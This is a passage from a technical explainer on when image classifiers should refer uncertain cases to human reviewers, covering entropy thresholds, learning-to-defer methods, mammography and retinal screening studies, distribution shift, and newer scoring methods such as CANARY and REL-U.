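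According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a fuller account of the study, the network's sensitivity on the uncertain exams was lower than the radiologists' at the same specificity, so referring those exams helped. On the certain exams, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the radiologists, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Referral by entropy therefore sent people exams that they read better than the network did, although Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on exams the network was unsure about.

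A simpler rule, which sent every exam with a malignancy score above a cut-off to radiologists, would have required them to read 91.1% of exams to match double reading. That rule only lets the network dismiss women with low scores. With two classes, entropy is low at both ends of the probability scale, so the hybrid rule also lets the network recall women with high scores. The network made 19% of recalls without a radiologist, and this may account for part of the saving, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy contains information that the score lacks. Most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, so a screening programme might not accept recalls made by the network alone.

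The results also assume that radiologists would read the uncertain exams as they did in the archive, where easy exams were mixed in. Nobody measured reading time, and reading 38% fewer exams may save less than 38% of the time if the remaining ones take longer. The exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably don't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

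### Choosing whoever is more likely to be right

Entropy measures only the network's uncertainty, but the best use of a reviewer's time also depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of these two images.

| Image | Network's probabilities | Entropy | Network right | Reader right | Change from referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.673 | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
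| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 90% | 99% | +9 points |

An entropy threshold refers image A, where the reader is more likely than the network to be wrong. The operator should refer image B.

Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the reviewer into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a model to pass cases selectively to a human decision maker, in order to improve both accuracy and fairness. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that this approach doesn't let the model adapt to the particular expert. They start from the ideal rule for minimising errors. If w(x) is the probability that the expert classifies image x correctly, the system should defer when

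maxₖ p(k|x) ≤ w(x)

Chow's rule, which compares the top probability with a fixed number, is the special case in which a referral always has the same cost.

To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the K ordinary classes. For a training image with true class y and expert answer m, the loss is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] log q_defer

where q is the softmax over all K + 1 outputs and 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert was wrong, the network learns only to predict the class. If the expert was right, it also learns to defer. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss is lowest when each class has output p(k|x) / (1 + w(x)) and deferral has w(x) / (1 + w(x)). For image B, these are 0.452 for the top class and 0.497 for deferral, so the network defers. For image A, they are 0.387 and 0.355, so it answers.

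An alternative keeps an ordinary classifier and trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers to the expert when the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. This also leads to the ideal rule if both models are good enough, but Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A classifier limited to a straight boundary does badly on both groups when it is trained to fit both. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier fit the smaller group well, because the expert handles the larger one.

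Deferring also takes up an expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as α × 1[expert wrong] + β, where β is the cost of consulting the expert. With α = 1, the system should defer only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the network's by more than β. It would still refer image B at β = 0.05, but not at β = 0.10.

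### CoDoC and other systems that use existing scores

An operator often can't retrain a commercial classifier, but can still use its scores to learn where people do better. Bondi and colleagues did a simple version of this with wildlife photographs, referring every image whose predicted probability of an animal lay between two limits. They tried different pairs of limits to find the one that gave the highest combined accuracy for a given referral rate. A two-class entropy threshold also selects a band of probabilities, but that band is always centred on 0.5. A band chosen from human answers can lie elsewhere, for example if people rarely miss an animal but often think they see one in an empty picture. Bondi and colleagues estimated that reviewing 1% of the images would take people at most about 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all of them.

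CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) applies this approach to medical images. Google DeepMind (2023) describes it as a system that learns when to rely on a predictive AI tool and when to defer to a clinician. For each case used to tune it, CoDoC needs the tool's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't need the images or access to the tool's internals.

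On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading and missed no more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial tools tested. Google DeepMind calls these settings hypothetical. As in the Dutch study, the clinicians' answers came from existing records.

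People and networks can also be better at different classes. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the network was better at early fibrosis. A decision model that divided the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. An entropy threshold doesn't account for these differences, because it treats equally uncertain predictions of cirrhosis and early fibrosis the same.

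### When entropy is enough

These methods need two labels for each training or tuning image: the true class and the answer a reviewer gave independently of the classifier. Ordinary training sets usually have only the first. If the true label comes from the same reviewer, that reviewer will appear never to make a mistake. Cancer registries, biopsies or a panel of other experts can provide an independent true label. Estimating a reviewer's accuracy to within five percentage points in each of five score bands takes about 1,000 answers from a reviewer who is right 85% of the time. The estimates may stop being valid when the reviewer changes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on training with missing expert answers and on controlling how much work each expert receives.

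When reviewers are about equally accurate on all images, the network's confidence alone is enough to decide which images to refer. The gain from referring an image is then the reviewers' accuracy minus the network's top probability, so the images with the lowest top probability should go first. Entropy gives exactly this order with two classes and approximates it with more. Assuming equal accuracy across images is reasonable if the reviewer has access to a nearly definitive test, such as a DNA test for an insect specimen.

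Entropy can also work when reviewers find the same images hard, as long as their accuracy falls more slowly than the network's as entropy rises. This held for the Dutch mammograms, but apparently not for the wildlife photographs. An operator can check by having people label a few hundred images from both sides of the threshold. If they are no more accurate than the classifier on the most uncertain images, those images need more information or a more skilled reader. If they are much more accurate on some images the classifier labels confidently, collecting enough human labels for learning to defer may be justified.

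### How people respond to a referral

Evaluations that reuse earlier human answers assume that people behave the same way when they know a system has passed them a case. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with their 198 participants. Each person judged 80 referred images. Twenty came with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The participants didn't know that the model had deferred on all 80.

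| Information shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two values follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people about the deferral improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully, but the experiment didn't time them. Showing the prediction made them less accurate overall. Compared with showing nothing, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so seeing those predictions could help less.

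With these gains and losses, showing the prediction would help overall only if the model were right on more than about 63% of the referred images. It was right on half of those in the experiment and 57.7% of those it referred in practice. In Leibig and colleagues' retinal simulation, the network was right on about 75% of the referred photographs, so hiding its prediction might not be the better choice there, but the break-even point would have to be measured again for doctors. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise, although the deferral note also helped the two wildlife experts who took the test.

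Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable response among clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians treated the first three cases without AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of its wrong ones.

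The researchers used the known diagnoses, not the model's uncertainty, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. This separates the clinicians' reaction from the quality of the uncertainty score. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
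|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The visible predictions for other conditions may also have drawn their attention away from the condition whose prediction was withheld. This second explanation would apply to a chest X-ray system that reports several findings and withholds some, but not to a classifier that gives one answer per image.

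The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians always handled the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of either change. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience or training may reduce the problem, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

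These reactions change h in the combined-accuracy formula. If a deferral message lowered the reader's accuracy on referred images from 85% to 78% in the example at the start of this section, the combined accuracy would fall from 94.6% to 93.2%, with no change in the classifier or its threshold. An operator should therefore measure h with reviewers who see the same message, and any prediction, that they will see in routine use.

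## When the images differ from the training data

The thresholds and guarantees above assume that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. In practice they often don't, for example when a clinic buys another camera or a hospital in another country adopts the system. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Entropy sometimes rises enough on unfamiliar images for the system to pass them to people, but nothing in the definition of entropy guarantees this.

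### Why an unfamiliar image can get low entropy

Softmax compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure how close an image is to the training data. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, its probabilities are exactly right, and both animals are equally common. If an image is 100 times as likely to turn up among cat photographs as among dog photographs, the probability of cat is 100/101, or 0.990, and the entropy is 0.056. An image that is a million times rarer in both groups gets the same probability and entropy, because the factor of a million cancels when softmax divides by the total.

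Entropy can fall as images become less like the training data. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that summarise what the network has detected. With two classes, the difference between the logits is proportional to the distance between the features and the class boundary. A difference of 4 gives a top probability of 0.982 and an entropy of 0.090. An image twice as far from the boundary, perhaps farther than any training image, has a difference of 8, a top probability of 0.9997 and an entropy of 0.003. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had an average top probability of 91% on random noise, which is unlike any image it was trained on.

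*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related problem, caused by classes missing from the training data. Suppose an image has a 9% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 90% chance of showing a fox, but the network was trained only on cats and dogs. It rescales the cat and dog probabilities to 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. A second image, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, has an entropy of 0.693, so an entropy threshold would refer the second image first. But answering "cat" would be wrong 91% of the time on the first image and 50% of the time on the second.

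### The RETINA benchmark

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested entropy-based referral under two realistic shifts. In their RETINA benchmark, networks classify whether a retinal photograph shows sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, meaning grade 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. In one test, they trained networks on 35,126 photographs from the American EyePACS collection and evaluated them on 42,670 other EyePACS photographs and 2,929 from the Indian APTOS collection. The Indian photographs came from different patients and equipment, and many were blurred or poorly lit.

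Band and colleagues ranked images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, referred the most uncertain share of each collection, and measured performance on the rest. The table gives the results for Monte Carlo dropout, averaged over six trained networks.

| Share referred | Accuracy, US images | AUC, US images | Accuracy, Indian images | AUC, Indian images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 94.0% |
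| 50% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| 70% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 88.2% | 65.3% |

Referring half the images caught about 86% of the network's errors on the US images but only about 55% on the Indian images. Picking half at random would have caught 50%. On the US images, the error rate was 9.1% before referral and 2.6% on the retained half. The remaining errors were 1.3% of the whole collection, so referral caught 7.8 of the 9.1 percentage points. On the Indian images, the error rate was 13.2% before referral and 11.9% on the retained half, which left errors on about 6% of the collection.

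A doctor reading the referred images might not notice the problem, because the network was wrong on about 16% of the referred US images and 15% of the referred Indian ones. The error rates differ greatly on the accepted images, which nobody checks.

The network must have been extremely confident in many of its errors on the Indian images. Its average log loss was 0.29 on the US images and 1.07 on the Indian ones, while always answering 50% would give 0.69. The network did worse than this baseline on the Indian images even though it classified 87% of them correctly, which is possible only if it gave the true class a tiny probability on some of the images it got wrong.

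Entropy was also a poor indicator that the Indian images were unfamiliar. A random Indian image had higher entropy than a random US image only 37.6% of the time, so with a threshold set on US images, the model would probably refer a smaller share of the Indian ones. An operator who watched only for a rise in referrals would miss the shift. Some of the Indian images may have been easy enough to warrant low entropy, but the model made more errors on the Indian images despite their generally lower entropy.

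The AUC figures could make the network look better or worse than it was. Before referral, AUC was higher on the Indian images than on the US ones, so a developer who checked nothing else might conclude that the network worked well in India. AUC on the retained images also depends on how many diseased and healthy eyes remain, so the later fall to 65.3% may look worse than it is. Accuracy on those images rose slightly. Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, uncertainty was no better than random referral on the Indian images. That is nearly true of Monte Carlo dropout, but referring the most uncertain half of the images caught about 70% of a deep ensemble's errors, even though its AUC also fell.

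Entropy doesn't always fail on APTOS, since Jaskari and colleagues found higher kappa values there after referral. Their networks predicted all five grades, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but one network's result on a new collection is a poor guide to how another will do there.

### A shift where referral worked

In RETINA's other test, the networks learned only from eyes with grades 0 to 2 and then classified 3,524 eyes with the more severe grades 3 and 4. All of these eyes have sight-threatening disease, so the only possible error is to miss it. Monte Carlo dropout detected the disease in 86.4% of them. With half the eyes referred, it detected the disease in 99.5% of the rest, so the referred half included about 98% of the misses. An ordinary single network improved from 74.4% to 93.2%.

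Severe retinopathy mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate retinopathy, so what the networks had learned still applied. When Monte Carlo dropout missed a severe case, its uncertainty estimate was usually high.

The test makes referral look somewhat more effective than it would be in a clinic, because it treats the severe eyes as a separate group and refers half of them. A clinic would use one threshold for both severe and milder eyes. With Monte Carlo dropout, a random severe eye had higher entropy than a random milder one only 35% of the time, so a threshold that refers half of the milder eyes would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones.

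### Methods that held up

Band and colleagues compared twelve methods on the US and Indian images. The shares of errors caught, given below, are calculated from the methods' accuracies with no images referred and with half of them referred.

| Method | Errors caught, US images | Errors caught, Indian images | Accuracy on retained Indian images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82% | 55% | 87.6% |
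| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 55% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble of three dropout networks | 87% | 52% | 88.0% |
| Function-space inference | 82% | 63% | 90.7% |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 86% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of three rank-1 networks | 86% | 72% | 93.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 81% | 75% | 92.1% |
| Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 81% | 76% | 93.7% |

Mean-field inference trains a Bayesian neural network by learning a separate bell curve for each weight. A rank-1 network has far fewer distributions to learn because it keeps ordinary weights and multiplies them by random factors built from two short lists of numbers per layer. Ensembles of each type and the single mean-field network were the only methods that kept an AUC above 90% on the Indian images when 70% of the images were referred.

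None of these methods detected that the Indian images were unfamiliar. Their entropies were about as high on the Indian images as on the US ones. The advantage over Monte Carlo dropout came from better ordering among the Indian images.

Some of the robust methods were less accurate on the US images. A single mean-field network classified only 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 89.3% for the rank-1 ensemble and 90.9% for Monte Carlo dropout. The methods also ranked differently on the severity test, so an operator can't assume that a method that handles one shift will handle another. With half of the severe eyes referred, mean-field inference detected 86.7% of the rest, well below Monte Carlo dropout's 99.5%.

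Function-space inference addresses unfamiliar images more directly. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from assumptions about the network's outputs instead of its weights. During training, they evaluate the network on additional sets of inputs and penalise it when its range of outputs departs from the one they assumed. This lets them encourage high uncertainty away from the training data. On the Indian images, the method caught more errors than Monte Carlo dropout but fewer than a deep ensemble. However, the developer has to choose the additional inputs without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

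A few labelled images from the new source can help. Band and colleagues also chose each method's settings, such as the learning rate, with the help of 733 Indian images that they didn't use for training. Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy on the Indian test images, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, while the deep ensemble's fell from 91.0% to 90.7%.

### Three ways for referral to fail

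A shift in the data can increase the number of errors, make entropy less reliable for ranking images by their risk of error, or make the acceptance threshold unsuitable. These problems need different responses. Suppose a system accepts images with entropy up to 0.20 and receives 1,000 images in each of these situations.

| Situation | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Referred | Wrong among referred |
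|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images like the training data | 600 | 12 (2%) | 400 | 88 (22%) |
| More hard images, same order | 400 | 8 (2%) | 600 | 132 (22%) |
| Worse order | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Same order, lower entropies | 850 | 50 (6%) | 150 | 50 (33%) |

With more hard images, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but entropy still identifies them. Accepted answers are as reliable as before, though the system refers 200 more images. The operator may need more staff to handle these referrals but can keep using entropy as the score.

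When the entropy ranking is worse, overall accuracy is still 90%, but the network is as likely to misclassify an accepted image as a referred one. Moving the threshold can't fix this, so the operator needs a better score, a different network or training images from the new source.

In the last row, the network has become more confident about every image, but the order of the images from most to least certain hasn't changed. The 600 most certain images still contain only 12 errors, but 850 images now fall under the fixed limit. A lower limit would restore the promised risk, but the operator needs labels from the new source to find it. Referring a fixed 40% of each batch would have avoided the problem.

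Real shifts combine these problems. In the thyroid study, the referral rate doubled on outside images, and the remaining suggestions still became less reliable. On the Indian retina images, the model made more errors and its uncertainty scores separated them less well from correct predictions, so the threshold no longer kept the error rate within its limit. Accepting half of the US images gave an error rate of 2.6% on about 21,000 photographs, enough to support a limit of 3% with 95% confidence. The same policy in India would have given an error rate of 11.9%. No stricter threshold in the published results would have brought Monte Carlo dropout within the 3% limit there, because its error rate was still 11.8% with 70% of the images referred.

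Labelling 100 accepted images would probably have revealed this, with about twelve errors instead of the two or three expected at the US rate.

### Corrupted photographs and natural variants of ImageNet

Tests on ImageNet show how much different shifts worsen the ranking of predictions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured how well top probability separates right from wrong answers for five networks trained or adapted on ImageNet. The corrupted images have 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels each. The renditions are artworks and other depictions of the same classes. ObjectNet is a separately collected set of photographs, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The table gives AUROC, shown for the corrupted images as a range over four groups of corruptions.

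| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Renditions | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.853–0.860 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.684 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.828–0.852 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.554 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.849–0.863 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.698 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.820–0.844 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.669 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.826–0.847 | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.624 |

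Corrupting the images makes networks less accurate, but it mostly left the ranking of predictions by entropy intact. Renditions and ObjectNet affected the ranking more, and on ImageNet-A the ranking was poor for every network. ResNet-50's result on ImageNet-A is partly due to how the dataset was collected, because its collectors kept photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Shin and Kim compared 20 scores but did not include Shannon entropy. The most similar scores were DOCTOR, which ranks images in the same order as the Gini index, and GEN, a generalised entropy that gives more weight to small probabilities. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC averaged over the corrupted images, renditions and ImageNet-A was 0.854 for top probability, 0.851 for DOCTOR and 0.799 for GEN. These results give little reason to expect entropy to do better than top probability on these shifts.

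### CANARY: adding a distance in feature space

Three recent methods use the network's features to try to supply information that softmax leaves out. All three were tested against top probability, and only the likelihood-ratio method was also tested against the logit margin. None was compared with Shannon entropy. The experiments had about a hundred classes or more, so the results against top probability may not hold for entropy, as they would with two classes.

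Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, lowers the confidence of an image whose features are unusual for its predicted class. It works with a finished network:

1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these directions and keep what is left, the residual. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
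3. Compare this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. The typicality s_r is the share of them with a larger distance. Put the top probability on the same kind of scale to get s_m.
4. Combine the two as S = w log s_m + (1 − w) log s_r, with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

Suppose one image has a high top probability, with s_m = 0.90, but very unusual features, with s_r = 0.02. Another has s_m = 0.50 and s_r = 0.60. With w = 0.8, their scores are −0.87 and −0.66, so CANARY ranks the second image higher. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.30 and −0.68, and the first image ranks higher because of its top probability. The chosen w ranged from 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 for ViT-B/16.

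Shin and Kim tested each of the five networks on 77 sets of shifted images. CANARY matched or improved on top probability's E-AURC in 382 of 385 cases, and the three losses were negligible. But most gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain on the natural variants was for EfficientNet-B4 on renditions, from 0.813 to 0.841. On ImageNet-A, the same network improved only from 0.624 to 0.640, which means many errors still ranked above correct answers.

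CANARY helped most where top probability was worst at ranking clean images. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker top-probability ranking gained 0.0042 in AUROC, compared with 0.0008 for the other.

The reason CANARY works is less certain. Shin and Kim argue that a useful distance must leave out the main directions of variation, because these separate the classes and top probability already reflects that separation. But on Swin-B, where CANARY gained about 0.008, removing anywhere from 0 to 512 of these directions changed the result by less than 0.001. Comparing an image with its predicted class rather than with the whole training set mattered more on ImageNet-A.

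Some of the gain might also be achieved without using features. The comparison left out the logit margin and tuned temperatures, which greatly improved the weak rankings in Cattelan and Silva's experiments. CANARY can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. It is easy to try, though, since it adds about 50 microseconds per image and needs no labels from the new source.

### Likelihood ratios

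*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives a score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be how common image x is among the images the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those the classifier gets wrong. Answering only when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold accepts the fewest errors of any rule that withholds the same share of correct answers.

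Nobody knows these two distributions, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances to training images. One version averages the logarithms of the distances in feature space to the 25 to 50 nearest training images that the network misclassified, then subtracts the same average for the nearest images that it classified correctly. If the distances are 4 to the misclassified images and 2 to the correctly classified ones, the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69.

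An image with distances of 40 and 20 scores 0.69, the same as one with distances of 4 and 2, although it is ten times as far from the training images. The overall distance cancels in the ratio, much as rarity cancels in softmax. In practice, a very distant image may be about equally far from both groups and score near zero, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Optimality under the lemma also depends on accurate estimates of p_c and p_w for the new images, which the training images may not provide.

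Heng and Soh tested the score on EVA, a network trained with ImageNet labels, and on a CLIP model, which matches images to written class names. Each test set except the first combined ordinary ImageNet images with shifted ones. The table gives NAURC, where lower is better.

| Network and test images | Top probability | Logit margin | Likelihood ratio | Ratio plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, clean only | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.187 | 0.159 |
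| EVA, with sketches | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.182 |
| EVA, with corrupted images | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.157 |
| CLIP, with renditions | 0.344 | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.115 |
| CLIP, with ImageNet-A | 0.179 | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| CLIP, average of seven test sets | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.163 |

The combined score was better than either part in every row, but most of the improvement over top probability came from the logit margin. In the CLIP average, switching to the margin lowered NAURC by 0.187, and adding the likelihood ratio lowered it by another 0.037. An operator can try the margin first, since it needs no training images. The likelihood ratio needs some labelled training images, but not many. On clean ImageNet with CLIP, the margin alone had a NAURC of 0.246, while the combined score had 0.229 with 1% of the labels and 0.187 with all of them.

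### Class probability with a density ratio

Narasimhan and colleagues consider images that belong to none of the known classes, so that any answer is wrong. Let p_in(x) be how common an image is in the familiar data and p_out(x) how common it is among outside images. The best rule refers the image when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − maxₖ pₖ) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the penalty for referring a familiar image and c_out the penalty for answering on one from outside the training distribution. If c_out is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Suppose c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2. For an image with a top probability of 0.98 and a density ratio of 0.01, the left side is 0.014 + 0.002 = 0.016, so the system answers. If the density ratio is 1, the left side is 0.214 and the system refers the image, even though the top probability is still 0.98.

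The density ratio is hard to estimate without knowing what outside images will look like. One approach replaces it with an existing measure of unusual features. When that measure was the size of the part of the features that familiar images rarely use, the rule beat top probability on five of eight ImageNet tests and lost on three. Performance was scored by a penalty for both ordinary errors and accepted outside images, averaged over coverages. Compared with top probability, the rule lowered the penalty from 0.241 to 0.145 when the outside images were celebrity faces, but raised it from 0.220 to 0.252 for textures. When the measure was the overall size of the features, the rule beat top probability in all ten comparisons on CIFAR-100 and lost all eight on ImageNet. A theoretically optimal rule can therefore do worse than top probability when its density estimate is poor.

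Another approach trains an additional output to distinguish familiar images from unlabelled images collected while the system is in use. When 10% of the unlabelled images came from the same outside source as the test images, this approach beat top probability on all seven CIFAR-100 tests. It suits systems such as wildlife cameras, which keep collecting images that may include unknown species.

The rule is less suitable when the classes stay the same and only the appearance changes, because it treats every outside image as an error. If it identified the Indian retina photographs as outside images, it could refer all of them, including the 87% that the network classified correctly.

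## Confident errors and unequal effects on familiar data

Entropy can also be low on wrong answers when new images come from the same source as the training data. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, tested five uncertainty methods on 5,920 photographs of skin lesions. Withholding the 20% of images with the highest entropy cut a deep ensemble's error rate in classifying lesions as malignant or not from 7.4% to 2.5%, so the withheld fifth contained about 73% of the errors. For each method, they also counted how many of the other four misclassified each image. Average entropy rose with this count but dipped on the images that all four got wrong.

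Switching methods would probably not have caught these errors. The five methods ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91, perhaps partly because they shared a network design and training images.

### Misleading cues

A spurious cue is a feature that often accompanies a class without being part of it, such as water behind a waterbird. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how a network comes to depend on one. The cue lets the network fit most training images correctly and confidently, so their loss flattens out and further training does little to teach the network about the bird itself. The network then memorises the few images where the cue doesn't help.

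Suppose a network measures evidence for "waterbird" over "landbird" as the difference between their logits. The bird adds 1 to this difference, a water background adds 3, and a land background subtracts 3.

| Photograph of a waterbird | Logit difference | Probability of waterbird | Answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 4 | 0.982 | Right | 0.090 |
| On a plain background | 1 | 0.731 | Right | 0.582 |
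| On land | −2 | 0.119 | Wrong | 0.365 |

An entropy threshold would refer the correct answer on the plain background before the wrong answer on land.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured this effect in three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, either switching between land and water or switching to another background of the same type. When the models used species names, switching between land and water changed the logit difference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching within the same type. With two classes, this difference alone determines the entropy.

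Koole and colleagues noticed a more dangerous cue, a measurement marker that a clinician had placed beside the lesion. It appeared in almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy. The network may have learned to treat the marker as a sign of a harmless lesion, although clinicians measure lesions that concern them. The researchers didn't test how much the marker affected the predictions.

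An ensemble can reveal a cue if its members learn to rely on different features. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), ensembles of three networks were trained to classify handwritten digits on data with a built-in shortcut. When the shortcut was strong enough, the members gave confident but conflicting answers on most test images, which makes the entropy of their averaged predictions high. But a score that is high on most images does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. And if all the members learn the same cue, they will make the same mistakes.

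Another approach checks the model's answer against features that people can name. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes a ship that a standard model confidently labels an automobile because the picture contains a road. The paper's method also measures how well the image matches concepts such as "four wheels", and gives the automobile label much lower confidence.

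### Wrong training labels and rare classes

Entropy reflects uncertainty about the label that annotators would give, which isn't always the true class. For example, sidewinders and Saharan horned vipers are snakes that look almost identical to non-experts. Suppose annotators labelled 10% of the sidewinders in a training set as horned vipers. For a sidewinder, a network that learned these frequencies exactly would give the correct class a probability of 0.9, with an entropy of 0.325, so the mistakes would make it less certain. If the annotators had mislabelled 95% of them, the network would wrongly predict "horned viper" with an entropy of only 0.199.

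Networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Collaborative Label Correction via Entropy Thresholding* (2021) followed a network as it trained on CIFAR-10 images, some with deliberately wrong labels. The network learned the correctly labelled images first and later fitted the wrong labels too, while its entropy fell towards zero. Low entropy was a good sign of a correct prediction only before the network began to fit the wrong labels. An operator who suspects that many labels are wrong therefore has a reason to stop training early.

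Rare classes can cause confident errors even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 1% of lesions are melanomas, and a certain appearance is five times as common among melanomas as among harmless moles. The probability that a lesion with this appearance is a melanoma is then 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%, and the entropy is 0.193. Answering "benign" is right 95% of the time but misses a melanoma whenever it is wrong, so accepting that answer makes sense if all errors count equally, but may not if missed melanomas count more.

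Rare classes don't always get low entropy. In Koole and colleagues' experiment, average entropy was higher on melanomas than on clearly benign lesions.

### REL-U: learning which classes get confused

Entropy doesn't depend on which classes receive the probability, so a prediction of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat has the same entropy as one of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for truck, even if the network often confuses dogs with cats and hardly ever confuses dogs with trucks. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, propose a score called REL-U that gives each pair of classes its own weight:

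s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If the weight is 1 for every pair of different classes, the score is the Gini index. REL-U instead learns the weights from labelled images that the network didn't train on:

1. Separate the images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong.
2. For each pair of classes, average the product pᵢpⱼ within each of the two sets.
3. Multiply the average for the errors by λ and subtract 1 − λ times the average for the correct answers.
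4. Replace negative results with zero, set the weight of each class with itself to zero, and rescale all the weights by the same factor.

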